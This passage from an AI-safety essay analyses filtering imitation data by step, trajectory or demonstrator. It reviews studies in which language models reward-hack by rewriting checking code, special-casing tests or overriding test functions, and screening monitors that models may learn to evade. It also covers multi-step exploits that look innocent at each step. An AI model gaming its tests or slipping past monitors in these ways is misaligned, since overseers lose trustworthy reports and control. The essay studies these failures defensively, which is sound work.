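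Judging steps with hindsight can also make the imitator worse. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of four files. Half the developers run a search that shows which file it is in, and the other half open a file at random. The first file they open is then the right one 62.5% of the time. A reviewer who already knows where the fault is may reject every search and every wrong file, because opening the right file immediately is the shortest path. The only accepted first steps are then lucky guesses. An imitator trained on them learns to open a file without searching, and because it doesn't know where the fault is, it opens the right file first only 25% of the time.

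A careful reviewer would accept the search, and the instructions in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* list exploration among the steps that can be good. But reviewers seem prone to rejecting such steps by mistake. He et al. found that o4-mini disagreed with people mainly over exploratory steps that were not wrong, which it judged more harshly than people did.

*Iris* (2026), a report by the AllSpark Team on AI agents that search the web, also warns that a turn that looks wasteful in isolation is often a legitimate exploratory step. The team first had a model criticize a sample of trajectories freely, then turned the most common faults into a list of criteria. A judge applied these criteria to each turn, with the question, the correct answer and the surrounding turns in view. To avoid filtering too much, the team masked at most 10% of the agent's turns in any trajectory.

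The limit keeps most of each record, but it applies to each trajectory, not to each decision. In a 100-step task, a reviewer could reject half of people's actions at each of ten decisions without exceeding the limit, and some trajectories could become 1,024 times as likely.

Being stricter doesn't necessarily help performance. He and colleagues tried several cut-offs on the web tasks, with 100,000 accepted steps each time.

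| Cut-off score | Success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% |
| 4 | 40.2% |
| 5 | 43.3% |
| 6 | 41.3% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Raising the cut-off from 2 to 4 produced about three quarters of the gain between the lowest cut-off and the best one. If the same holds for human data, a developer could reject only the clearly bad steps and keep most of the benefit. This would also distort the data much less, since the density ratio gains another factor at every step where the reviewer rejects something.

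### Step filtering with human demonstrations

Some evidence from human data comes from robotics. In *SCIZOR*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) replaced the reviewer with a model of progress, trained to estimate how much time had passed between two images from a demonstration. They applied it to two-second clips. If the first and last images look only half a second apart, the robot has made half a second's progress in two seconds, and the clip gets a score of 1.5 for lost time.

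The method divides this score among the steps in the clip, then averages each step's result with the mean for its whole trajectory, on the grounds that a careless operator affects every step. It removes high-scoring steps and near-duplicates, but if the imitator uses a history, the removed steps stay in it.

On robomimic's demonstrations by several people, this raised success by 5.4 percentage points over training on everything, but it did no better than DemInf, the trajectory filter that favours predictable demonstrations. On Sirius-Fleet, a set of real-robot recordings that mixes the robots' own attempts with human corrections, it raised success by 32.9 points over training on everything and beat DemInf by 19.2 points.

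The researchers attribute this to robomimic's three levels of operator skill, which make quality differ mainly between trajectories. In Sirius-Fleet, quality varies within trajectories, so a step filter can help more. Even the step filter uses the trajectory's average, and leaving it out lowered success on robomimic's can-moving task from 87.3% to 81.3%. So the one comparison on purely human data gives no reason to prefer filtering by step over filtering by trajectory.

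The filter removed almost 30% of the robomimic data. In a sample of what it flagged in the two datasets, the researchers found that the most common categories were slow motion, failed attempts to grasp or hold something, and pauses. People normally slow down and pause as they work, so an imitator trained without those steps may move faster than its demonstrators did. The researchers acknowledge that the method's assumption of steady progress is wrong for tasks like stirring food or waiting for it to cook. The filter might also remove useful moments when an operator looks around before choosing which arm to use.

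### The case for supervising the process

Judging how an AI system works instead of what it achieves is called process supervision, and step filtering is one form of it. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, makes a general argument for it:

1. Developers can judge a system by its results or by whether each part of its work makes sense.
2. For many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, results come too late or cost too much to collect.
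3. Measures of results are proxies, so a capable system that optimizes them will eventually game them if that is easier than doing the work.
4. People can break long tasks into short ones that make sense in isolation, and can demonstrate or judge each of these.
5. If final results play no part in training, the system has no measure of results to game.

Ought concludes that developers should supervise the process wherever they can. An early experiment suggested that this need not hurt performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared a model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution with one trained to judge only the final answer. Each model then picked the best of many solutions. The model that judged steps picked correct answers more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this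 would carry over beyond mathematics.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that people can break up long tasks. Ought calls this the fundamental problem to solve, and concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results replaced more structured ones. It expects most systems to combine the two approaches. One example is a business adviser that imitates actions people chose without hindsight, then uses predicted long-term results to choose among those that look similarly good. This is close to a quantilizer with a reviewed base distribution, and the predicted result is still a proxy that an exploit could raise.

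The step filters described above only partly fit the argument. He and colleagues kept only successful trajectories before they reviewed any steps, and they repeatedly revised the grading instructions to get the most consistent performance from the trained agents. Results therefore influenced the standard for judging the process. A reader of Ought's post on the AI Alignment Forum predicted this kind of pressure, asking why anyone who maintains such a system would resist optimizing it for results. The reply was that maintainers also want to avoid bad behaviour in new situations, which is a risk of optimizing for results alone with no insight into how the system gets them.

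### Persuasive steps and delayed harm

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined a version of process supervision favoured by Holden Karnofsky. The AI proposes a step, and an auditor sometimes judges the proposal before anyone carries it out. The training signal comes only from that judgement, so the AI would get no reward for gaining money or influence through its actions. Byrnes agrees that this solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding such behaviour.

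But it also trains the AI to propose steps that look better than they are, with explanations that could become manipulative. Karnofsky replies that a tendency to impress auditors is not the kind that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes is inclined to accept this. The reply is less reassuring for a quantilizer, whose guarantee depends on ordinary hidden harms as well as catastrophes.

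Filtering human records creates less of this pressure, at least if the demonstrators were trying to do the job and not to please a reviewer. The filter still keeps any harmful steps the reviewer fails to recognise. Claude missed 72% of the harmful steps in the check on software repairs, and a model trained to imitate the filtered records would learn them.

Byrnes also argues that auditors lack context. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier how it tempers the steel in its bolts. To recognise this as a good idea, the auditor might need to know almost as much about the project as the AI does. Byrnes's auditor has to pick the useful proposal out of thousands that look similar, because an AI trained only on audits has no other reason to prefer it. A reviewer filtering human data has an easier task, because the engineer who wrote to the supplier already knew why the question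 was useful, and the reviewer only has to not reject the message. But if reviewers regularly reject steps they don't understand, the imitator will lose the habits of the most specialised people.

The same goes for good actions that nobody can explain. Byrnes gives the example of move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, and he regards losing such actions as a serious drawback. This loss matters less for a base distribution that is supposed to contain only what people do.

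Harm that appears late is a more serious problem for step filters. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied how long errors take to show when AI agents carry out computer tasks that span several applications, and found a median of 17 steps in its test. It contrasts this with AgentNet, the human demonstrations collected for OpenCUA. The reviewer there compares only the screens before and after each step, so it can detect only errors that show within one step. The reviewer's instructions, reproduced in *CUARewardBench* (2025), are to mark a step as incorrect if it didn't produce the expected change, and as redundant if it was unnecessary or unrelated to the task.

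A developer who switches off a failing test would pass this check, because the test is now off, as expected. The harm comes many steps later, when someone submits the repair with the test still off.

Showing the reviewer what happened after a step can reveal delayed harm. The judge in *Iris* saw a fixed window of surrounding turns, which helps only if the harm appears within the window. Showing the whole trajectory would remove that limit, but a reviewer who knows that all the tests passed may be too lenient about the earlier steps. To keep results out of the training signal, Karnofsky's auditors judge a step before it happens, so they have to predict delayed harm.

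Byrnes also doubts that an AI's safety would come from process supervision. He is more reassured by an AI that learns almost entirely by imitating human text, because it would plan only in ways typical of people, and people don't typically launch coups against humanity. He thinks process supervision could undermine this if the AI is free to reason as it likes between audited steps. A similar argument favours filtering a base distribution lightly, since each rejection replaces some of what people do with what a reviewer prefers.

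### Are step labels necessary?

Collecting a judgement on every step is expensive, and theoretical work suggests that outcomes might be enough. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider data in which every step has a true reward but only each trajectory's total is recorded. They fit a function that assigns a reward to each action in each situation, so that the rewards in each trajectory add up as closely as possible to its recorded total. A developer can then use these rewards as step labels.

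For tasks of H steps and n recorded trajectories, the error in estimating a new policy's total reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C × L/n)

Here L grows slowly with the number of candidate reward functions. C is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it there.

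Surprisingly, C can replace the density ratio for whole trajectories, which is never smaller than C and can be exponentially larger. In the earlier example of ten steps with two equally common actions at each, always taking the accepted action makes that path 1,024 times as likely, but C is 2 if the situation includes only the step number.

Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step labels, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task. But going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the bound by about 32, and offsetting that would take 1,000 times as many trajectories. The result also concerns reinforcement learning, not imitation.

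They also prove that a policy's advantages can serve as optimal step rewards. An action's advantage is how much it changes the expected result compared with the policy's average behavior. Success conditioning already shifts each action's frequency in proportion to its advantage, so it partly acts as a step filter without any step labels.

However, the theorem assumes that the recorded total is the true one. If the company's tests count an altered test as a pass, the fitted rewards will credit the edit that altered it, and more data will only reduce the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. A reviewer who recognises the edit adds information that no number of test results would provide. The best reason to pay for step review is therefore to catch what the score misses, which requires reviewers who are good at recognising exploits.

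## Which unit rewards exploiting the measure?

Any of the three filters can raise or lower the share of exploits in the data. Suppose 80% of the company's staff are careful and alter a test in 2% of their repairs, while the other 20% cut corners and alter a test in 40% of theirs. Everyone makes the same number of repairs. A repair with an altered test always passes, and one without passes 60% of the time. Each repair has exactly one point where a developer could alter a test.

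### Five filters on the same records

Exploits make up 9.6% of all repairs in the raw records, with 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6% coming from careful staff and 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% from corner-cutters.

If the company keeps only the repairs that pass, it keeps every exploit and 60% of the honest repairs. That is 9.6% + 0.6 × 90.4% = 63.8% of all records, and exploits make up 9.6/63.8 = 15.0% of the records it keeps.

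The company could instead keep the 20% of its people with the highest pass rates. A careful developer passes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 60.8% of the time, and a corner-cutter passes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. If each person's record is long enough, the top 20% are all corner-cutters, and 40% of the retained repairs are exploits.

An independent audit would reverse this. If an auditor inspects a sample of each person's ordinary repairs and the company excludes everyone who cuts corners, only the careful staff's 2% remains.

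The result of a step filter depends on the reviewer. If 9.6% of edits are exploits and a reviewer accepts 10% of exploits and 95% of honest edits, the accepted exploits are 0.096 × 0.1 = 0.0096 of all edits and the accepted honest edits are 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.8588, so exploits make up 0.0096/0.8684 = 1.1% of what is kept. With a second reviewer who accepts 99% of exploits and 80% of honest edits, that share is 0.0950/(0.0950 + 0.7232) = 11.6%. A person who judges edits by whether they bring the tests closer to passing would behave like the second reviewer, accepting nearly every altered test and rejecting a lot of honest investigation.

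The last column of the table adds a 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the repairs of an imitator trained on the filtered data. More than a tenth of those repairs pass, so the quantilizer picks at random among the passing ones. Even after filtering, the imitator's honest repairs pass only 60% of the time, because it can't reproduce the luck that helped some demonstrations pass.

| Filter | Share retained | Exploits in the data | Exploits among the quantilizer's picks |
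|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Keep repairs that pass | 63.8% | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| Keep the fifth of people with the best pass rates | 20% | 40.0% | 52.6% |
| Exclude corner-cutters after an audit | 80% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Step review, accepting 10% of exploits and 95% of honest edits | 86.8% of edits at the critical point | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Step review, accepting 99% of exploits and 80% of honest edits | 81.8% of edits at the critical point | 11.6% | 18.0% |

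The large differences in how much these filters retain don't explain the results. If the company kept a random third of the passing repairs, it would retain about 21% of the records, and exploits would still make up 15.0% of them, compared with 40% if it kept the fifth of people with the best pass rates. If it kept the 80% of people with the best pass rates, it would drop a quarter of the careful staff and none of the corner-cutters. The exploit share would then be (0.08 + 0.012)/0.8 = 11.5%, compared with 2% for an audit that keeps the same number of people.

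A simple rule covers all the filters in the table. Write the odds of an exploit as the number of exploits divided by the number of honest repairs. Then:

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of exploits kept)/(share of honest repairs kept)

A filter's multiplier is the fraction of exploits it keeps divided by the fraction of honest repairs it keeps, so the filter lowers the share of exploits only if the multiplier is below 1. The multiplier is 1/0.6 = 1.67 for the filter on passing tests, 0.1/0.95 = 0.11 for the good reviewer and 0.99/0.8 = 1.24 for the bad one. Keeping the fifth of people with the highest pass rates retains 83% of the exploits and only 13% of the honest repairs, a multiplier of about 6.3.

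Accuracy can be a misleading substitute for this multiplier. Because 90.4% of the edits are honest, a reviewer who accepted every edit would have 90.4% accuracy but remove no exploits.

### The same unit with a better signal

Suppose the company stores a copy of the original tests where developers can't edit it, and runs that copy on the old repairs. If the altered tests were hiding unfixed faults, those repairs now fail, so a trajectory filter based on the protected tests keeps no exploits. The ranking of people also reverses, because corner-cutters now pass 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and careful staff pass 0.98 × 0.6 = 58.8%. Filtering by person still keeps the top fifth, but they are now all careful, and exploits make up 2% of their original repairs instead of 40%. However, the protected tests would also fail a developer who honestly removed a feature along with its tests.

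The reverse comparison holds the signal fixed and changes the unit. If the company uses the good reviewer's verdicts to drop whole repairs instead of masking edits, exploits again make up 1.1%, because each repair has only one point where an exploit is possible. The company could also keep only the fifth of people with the fewest rejections. The good reviewer rejects something in 39% of a corner-cutter's repairs and 6.7% of a careful developer's, so the company would keep careful developers and the exploit share would be 2%. With the bad reviewer, those rates are 12.4% and 19.6%, so the company would keep corner-cutters and the share would be 40%.

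In this example, the signal matters more than the unit. Every unit gives 2% or less with the good reviewer and more than the raw 9.6% with the bad one. A bad signal shifts the data most when the filtering is by person.

More data makes this worse, because longer records give a more reliable estimate of a pass rate that includes the exploits. If the company breaks ties at random, a corner-cutter ranks above a careful developer about 77% of the time with ten repairs each, about 95% of the time with 50, and nearly always with 250. Even if the corner-cutters' honest repairs passed only 35% of the time, their overall record would still match the careful staff's.

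### Habitual, occasional and distributed exploits

The corner-cutters' exploits are habitual and account for five sixths of the total. Filtering by person removes nearly all of these exploits if the signal is good, but makes them a larger share of the remaining data if it is bad.

Careful developers occasionally submit exploits, which make up 2% of their repairs. No filter on people can remove these exploits without removing the careful developers too, so an audit of people can't reduce the share below 2% here. Keeping only repairs that pass the tests raises the share of exploits among careful developers' repairs from 2% to 0.02/0.608 = 3.3%.

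The increase is larger if people cheat mainly when they are stuck. Suppose half of the repairs are hard, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time on those and 90% of the time on the rest. Suppose also that careful staff alter tests in 4% of hard repairs and never in the others. They still cheat in 2% of repairs overall, but exploits make up 0.04/(0.04 + 0.96 × 0.3) = 12.2% of the hard repairs that pass. If a company relies on its most careful people for examples of hard repairs and keeps only those that pass the tests, about one example in eight is an exploit.

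Exploits can also span several steps that each look harmless. A developer might move a failing test into a folder for slow tests, later change a setting so that slow tests don't run by default, and then submit the repair. Teams also do each of these things for good reasons. If the reviewer accepts each step as often as its honest alternatives, a step filter doesn't change how common the exploit is.

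A slightly suspicious reviewer gives only modest protection against exploits. When the evidence of an exploit is scattered over a repair, dropping the whole repair makes better use of it than masking steps. Suppose the 9.6% of repairs that are exploits all take this three-step form, everyone who moves the test goes on to finish the exploit, and the reviewer independently accepts 80% of the exploit's steps and 95% of honest ones. If the company drops every repair with a rejected step, the odds of an exploit are multiplied by (0.8/0.95)³ = 0.60, and exploits make up 6.0% of what remains. With step masking, only rejections of the opening move make the imitator exploit less. Once the test is in the slow folder, an imitator that conditions on the history learns to finish the exploit from the examples that the reviewer accepted. The odds are then multiplied by 0.8/0.95 = 0.84, which leaves 8.2%.

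*MONA* (2025) proposes a remedy for such exploits in reinforcement learning, close to Karnofsky's version of process supervision. It trains the agent only on each action's immediate reward, which includes an overseer's forward-looking approval, so later rewards can't reinforce an innocent-looking early step.

This removes an agent's incentive to discover multi-step exploits. It would help less with a model that imitates human records, because the people in those records already planned the exploit, and the model can copy their steps without being rewarded for them. A quantilizer that ranks complete repairs by their test results would then favour the finished exploit.

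### When a filter on the proxy lets exploits through

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured what happens when a few exploits get through an outcome filter. They gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one containing the puzzle and a space for the answer, and the other containing the code that checked the answer. A model could pass the check by solving the puzzle, rewriting the checking code or changing the puzzle's numbers. The researchers could calculate whether a model had solved the original puzzle, so they knew exactly which successes were exploits.

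Researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check in the files. About 1.2% of these were exploits, which o4-mini resorted to when it couldn't find a solution. They trained other models to imitate the retained attempts, then used reinforcement learning with the same faulty check as the reward.

Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the check. Most of the others did so if they imitated the filtered data before reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in over 96% of its final attempts, while Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated. When the researchers removed every exploit before the imitation stage and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

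In three small models trained on 2,000 examples each, the sharp rise in cheating came later when exploits made up 5% of the examples than when they made up 10% or 20%. Models also seemed to learn a particular method of cheating from the exploits. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checking code, while a model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number.

Reinforcement learning selects much more strongly than quantilization. If exploits make up 1.2% of a base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer can choose them at most 12% of the time. This limit is a reason someone might prefer a quantilizer, although 12% is still a lot of cheating from a data set that looks almost clean.

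### Honest outcomes with suspicious reasoning

Even a filter that judges every outcome correctly can keep data that teaches a model to exploit the measure. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on coding problems that came with several tests, one of them wrong. A correct program would fail the wrong test, so to pass them all, the model had to special-case its program by writing in the expected answer for that test's input.

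The experiment had four stages:

1. The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining exploits. This left 146 examples, many of which they checked by hand.
3. They trained the model on these honest answers, but without the instruction that had encouraged special-casing.
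4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model exploited the tests significantly more often than the baseline, although every answer in its training data was honest. Exploitation went down when the researchers left the instruction in place during training.

They think the cause was the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. An AI judge found that 50% of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the reasoning discussed adding a condition to satisfy the faulty tests, but the final program was correct. The filter kept the reasoning along with the program because the program was correct, so the imitator also learned to reason about special-casing.

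Among the other models, training on the data increased exploitation in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already exploited the tests often. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more exploitation than training with it. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect can't depend entirely on hidden quirks that pass only between copies of the same model, although such quirks may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

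One reader suggested that the filter had removed the problems where the model tends to cheat, leaving mostly problems where it talks about cheating but doesn't do it. Azarbal replied that, with ten answers per problem, the researchers could usually find an honest one even for tempting problems. This only partly answers the objection, since a problem with ten dishonest answers still drops out. Another reader doubted that the AI judge had caught every exploit. Azarbal had found and removed two or three that it missed, and had seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

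Another objection was to the claim that the training and test problems came from the same distribution. Filtering out the exploits makes the training data differ from what the model meets in testing, where nobody filters anything. This is true of every filter on demonstrations.

Some readers also found the result less surprising than the researchers did. When a model answers under an instruction and then learns from those answers with the instruction removed, developers would expect the instruction's influence to carry over. The researchers agree that the direction of the effect was predictable, but not that the effect would outweigh an entire data set of honest answers. They also say that this mechanism almost certainly isn't why leading models exploit their tests today.

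The most useful missing experiment is a form of step masking, in which the model is trained on the answers alone or the reasoning gets less weight in the loss. One reader proposed this and guessed that most of the effect would vanish. If so, a step filter that treats reasoning as a series of steps would have an advantage over an outcome filter here, provided the reviewer rejects thoughts about cheating as well as cheating itself. But masking all such thoughts would also remove the examples where the model considers an exploit and explicitly rejects it, and those may be worth imitating.

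Filtering also can't remove a tendency that the imitator had before training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), half of the training trajectories contained exploits. A perfect filter removed all of them, but the model trained on the rest still cheated about 30% of the time when a prompt encouraged it, as often as it had before training. The paper's own method is meant to confine the unwanted behaviour to a part of the model that developers can then remove. It reduced the cheating to zero in 99 test tasks.

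### Screening during reinforcement learning

A developer can also filter repeatedly while a model learns. Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model had access to the name of the function that would test its program. If it defined a function with that name, its version replaced the real one. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole 0.09% of the time. After training without a safeguard, it passed only its own fake tests in 79% of cases, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests.

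The researchers compared two safeguards. Screening removes the answers that a monitor flags, so they have no effect on training. This is trajectory filtering, repeated for each batch of answers. A penalty keeps the flagged answers but subtracts as much reward as a correct solution earns, so the model learns to avoid them.

With a perfect monitor, screening cut exploitation to 0.9% and the penalty cut it to about zero. The remaining 0.9% under screening seems to come from correct answers that also replaced the tests. The monitor didn't flag those because the programs worked, so training continued to reward replacing tests. An outcome filter on the company's records would also miss a developer who fixes the fault properly but disables a test to be safe.

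Screening became unreliable with weaker monitors. As a monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 67% of answers correctly on a separate set of examples but only about 50% during training. It still caught 85–95% of the exploits, so most of its mistakes were false alarms. Even so, two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to exploit the loophole. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, did better, but one of the runs that used it for screening also failed.

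Across all the monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Most runs either had little or no exploitation or reached rates of 40–60%, and a monitor's overall accuracy didn't predict which would happen. No run failed when the probe was used for penalties, at about 80% accuracy, but one run in three failed with penalties from an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate. Higher accuracy did go with better programming, and at equal accuracy, screening harmed programming slightly less than penalties did, by 2.3 points.

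False alarms contributed to some of the failures. When the monitor removed more than half of the answers, the few exploits it missed strongly influenced what remained, especially as correct answers were rare. By the earlier rule, the monitor kept too small a share of the honest work. The model may also have learned to evade the monitors. In the runs that failed, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of them, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the Haiku monitor was much worse at judging long answers. There were only a few runs of each kind, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

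*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) tested a single round of filtering. It took a model that was starting to exploit its tasks, kept its answers with correct final results, removed the suspected exploits and trained on the rest. This recovered much of the model's real ability, but not as much as training without a loophole.

### How much of this applies to human records?

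The arithmetic applies whoever produced the data, but it doesn't establish how often people exploit a check. The 1.2% in the puzzle experiment describes o4-mini and doesn't estimate the rate for software developers.

None of these experiments can compare all three units, because the training data came from models rather than from different people. There were no careful and careless demonstrators to separate, so the prediction that selecting people by track record will concentrate habitual exploits is based on the worked example and on what is known about people.

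The result about suspicious reasoning probably carries over to human data only in part, because keystrokes and edits reveal much less of a person's thinking than written reasoning reveals of a model's. But some traces would survive, such as edits showing that a developer typed in a special case, deleted it and then fixed the fault. The missing instruction also has a human counterpart. If a manager tells the staff to get the tests passing by tonight whatever it takes, and the records omit that message, the imitator will learn to work as though it were always under that pressure. Quirks that pass only between similar models shouldn't be a problem with purely human data.

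Screening failures seem least relevant to a fixed archive. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers after every update, so training can reinforce whatever the monitor misses. Records that people made last year don't change when the company filters them today. If the company keeps collecting records, however, people can adapt their behavior to the filter.

### Demonstrators who know the measure

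In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) studied the standardized test answers of every pupil in grades 3 to 8 of Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000. They estimate that teachers or administrators seriously cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year, for example by changing pupils' answers.

They looked for two kinds of evidence. One was suspicious answers, such as a block of identical answers to consecutive hard questions from many pupils in a weak class. The other was a large gain that didn't last, because pupils who hadn't learned anything would do badly the next year. They ranked each class's average gain against all others on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated:

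score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A talented teacher's class that ranks at 0.95 and then 0.60 scores only 0.90 + 0.16 = 1.06. A company looking only at this year's gains would rate the two teachers equally. The two kinds of evidence tended to appear together in classrooms where cheating was likely, but were largely unrelated in honest classrooms.

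Much of the cheating was habitual. A class with signs of cheating in one subject was more likely to have them in others, and the signs tended to recur in the same classrooms over the years. Incentives also mattered. After new leadership made the test more important in 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. Cheating was also rarer where it was harder to do, such as in mixed-grade classes that took two different tests at once. Levitt remarks in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* that neither side of the debate over high-stakes testing had worried about outright cheating.

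In 2002, the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that scores fell heavily in the classrooms already identified as likely cheaters. Classrooms that had made large gains but looked honest kept those gains, as did classrooms chosen at random. Like the protected copy of the tests proposed for the software company, the retest checked the results with a measure that the people being evaluated couldn't alter.

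These were teachers, not people recording training data, and their schools' standing depended on the scores. A developer may care much less about whether an imitator learns from their repairs. But if the company pays a bonus for repairs it keeps, or employs only the contractors who rank well, the incentives are similar. The filter then changes the behaviour it selects from, so calculations based on the old records can't bound the effect. If careful staff start altering tests in 6% of repairs instead of 2%, exploits rise from 9.6% to 12.8% of the raw data, and even after a perfect audit excludes all the corner-cutters, 6% of the remaining repairs are exploits. Records from before the staff knew about the filter don't have this problem.

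People would probably exploit each unit differently. A ranking of people rewards a steady habit of inflating the score. A pass mark for each repair makes cheating most tempting when an honest attempt is about to fail. Under step review, a developer who wanted to cheat would try to make each edit look ordinary. Jacob and Levitt point out that a sophisticated teacher could avoid suspicious blocks of answers by skipping some questions or changing answers to different questions for different pupils. When Jacob and Levitt altered answers themselves to test their detection method, it missed many cases of moderate cheating.

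## Which unit suits which fault in the data?

The best unit of filtering depends on how far a fault extends beyond the place where someone noticed it. A cheating teacher often alters many pupils' answers and does it again the next year, so one altered answer sheet is a good reason to doubt the teacher's other results. But if a developer once runs a command in the wrong folder, that isn't a good reason to doubt their other work.

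| Fault | Example | Unit to filter |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated slip | Running a command in the wrong folder | Step |
| General low skill | Clumsy edits in most repairs | Demonstrator |
| Skill that varies by situation | Good at most repairs, poor at payment code | Demonstrator, separately for each kind of task |
| Bad plan carried out well | Carefully rewriting a whole page to fix one word | Trajectory |
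| Deliberate sabotage | Hiding a security hole in an occasional repair | Demonstrator |

Counting the flagged repairs per developer can help to tell a problem with one person from occasional slips. If 20 developers make 100 repairs each and a reviewer flags 40 of the 2,000, the average is two flags per developer. If the flags fell at random, fewer than one developer in 50 would have more than five. A developer with 25 therefore suggests a problem with that person, while 40 flags spread evenly look more like slips.

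### Slips and low skill

Step filtering suits brief mistakes because the rest of the recording is still good. *GR-RL* (2025), a ByteDance project, trained a robot to lace a shoe using recordings of people steering it remotely. Even experienced operators hesitated and made failed attempts, so excluding the weaker operators would not have solved the problem. Most recordings ended in success, so filtering by outcome would have removed few of them.

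The researchers marked the moments when an operator had to retry, and treated the recording up to each one as a failed attempt. They trained a model on the successes and failures to estimate progress towards lacing the shoe. The robot's success rate rose from 45.7% to 61.6% when they left out the steps where this estimate was about to drop sharply.

Estimated progress also jumped when the lace was put down on purpose to get a better grip, a useful step that looked like a setback. The prediction of a simpler model, trained only to predict how much of the attempt had elapsed, barely changed. This is a reason to be careful with filters that measure progress by time, as Zhang and colleagues' filter did.

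With the same cut-offs, their step filter removed almost 30% of the robomimic data, where operators differed in skill, but only 7.9% of Sirius-Fleet, where quality varied within each recording. Yet the filter helped much more on Sirius-Fleet.

If someone is bad at the whole task, a step filter has to reject many of their steps, and the density ratio grows with every step. Excluding one person out of many changes the data far less, but if most people are bad at the task, excluding them can cause a serious loss of data.

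### How AlphaStar selected human games

DeepMind's AlphaStar, an AI system for the strategy game StarCraft II, is an early example of filtering by person and then by trajectory. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate players rated above 3500, the top 22%, using 971,000 recorded games. They then continued training (fine-tuning) on about 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200. This raised its win rate against a strong built-in opponent from 87% to 96%, before any reinforcement learning.

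*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later study of learning from recorded games alone, compared several ways of selecting the data. It measured each imitator's win rate against a built-in opponent.

| Games used for training | Recordings | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players above 6000, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
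| Players above 3500, then fine-tuning on wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Strict filtering from the start made the imitator worse, probably because it left too little data. In another test, a tenth of the recordings gave nearly the best result, but games by players rated above 6000 make up only 2.3% of the data. Each row comes from a single training run, though the differences are large.

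Training on everyone's games and then fine-tuning on the best ones avoided this loss, but it is less convenient for a quantilizer. If a developer only filters the data and keeps 2.3% of the records, no trajectory becomes more than 43 times as common. A fine-tuned imitator falls somewhere between the full and filtered data sets, so the developer can't calculate a limit on its behaviour just by counting records.

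AlphaStar's three imitators had an average rating of about 3,700, even after fine-tuning on data from players rated above 6,200. The chess models, by contrast, outplayed their demonstrators. Demonstrators' ratings are therefore a poor guide to an imitator's strength, which can be lower or higher than theirs.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* also used ratings without excluding anyone. During training, the model received the rating of the player it was imitating. When the model played, the researchers set this input to the highest value. A software company could do the same with a rating for each developer.

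When a person's skill varies by situation, as ILEED allows, the company can also apply this approach, or exclusion, separately to each kind of task. For example, it could leave out a developer's payment repairs and keep the rest. But the categories need to be broad, because if someone's 100 repairs are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each pass rate is based on only ten repairs.

### Bad plans carried out well

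A developer who has to correct a spelling mistake on a login page might rewrite the whole page. Once the rewrite has started, each edit can be careful and sensible as a next step, so a reviewer who judges each step only against the earlier ones will accept them all. Masking could help if the reviewer recognises the step where the developer decided to rewrite the page. Otherwise, someone has to judge the whole repair.

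Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, ran into this problem with a voice assistant. Their data came from AI models, not people. A small model produced conversations, and a larger one graded every token (a word or part of a word) given everything before it. They explain that such a grader "never rejects trajectory-level habits", because once the assistant has started doing something wrong, the next word can still be a good continuation.

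Three habits survived this training:

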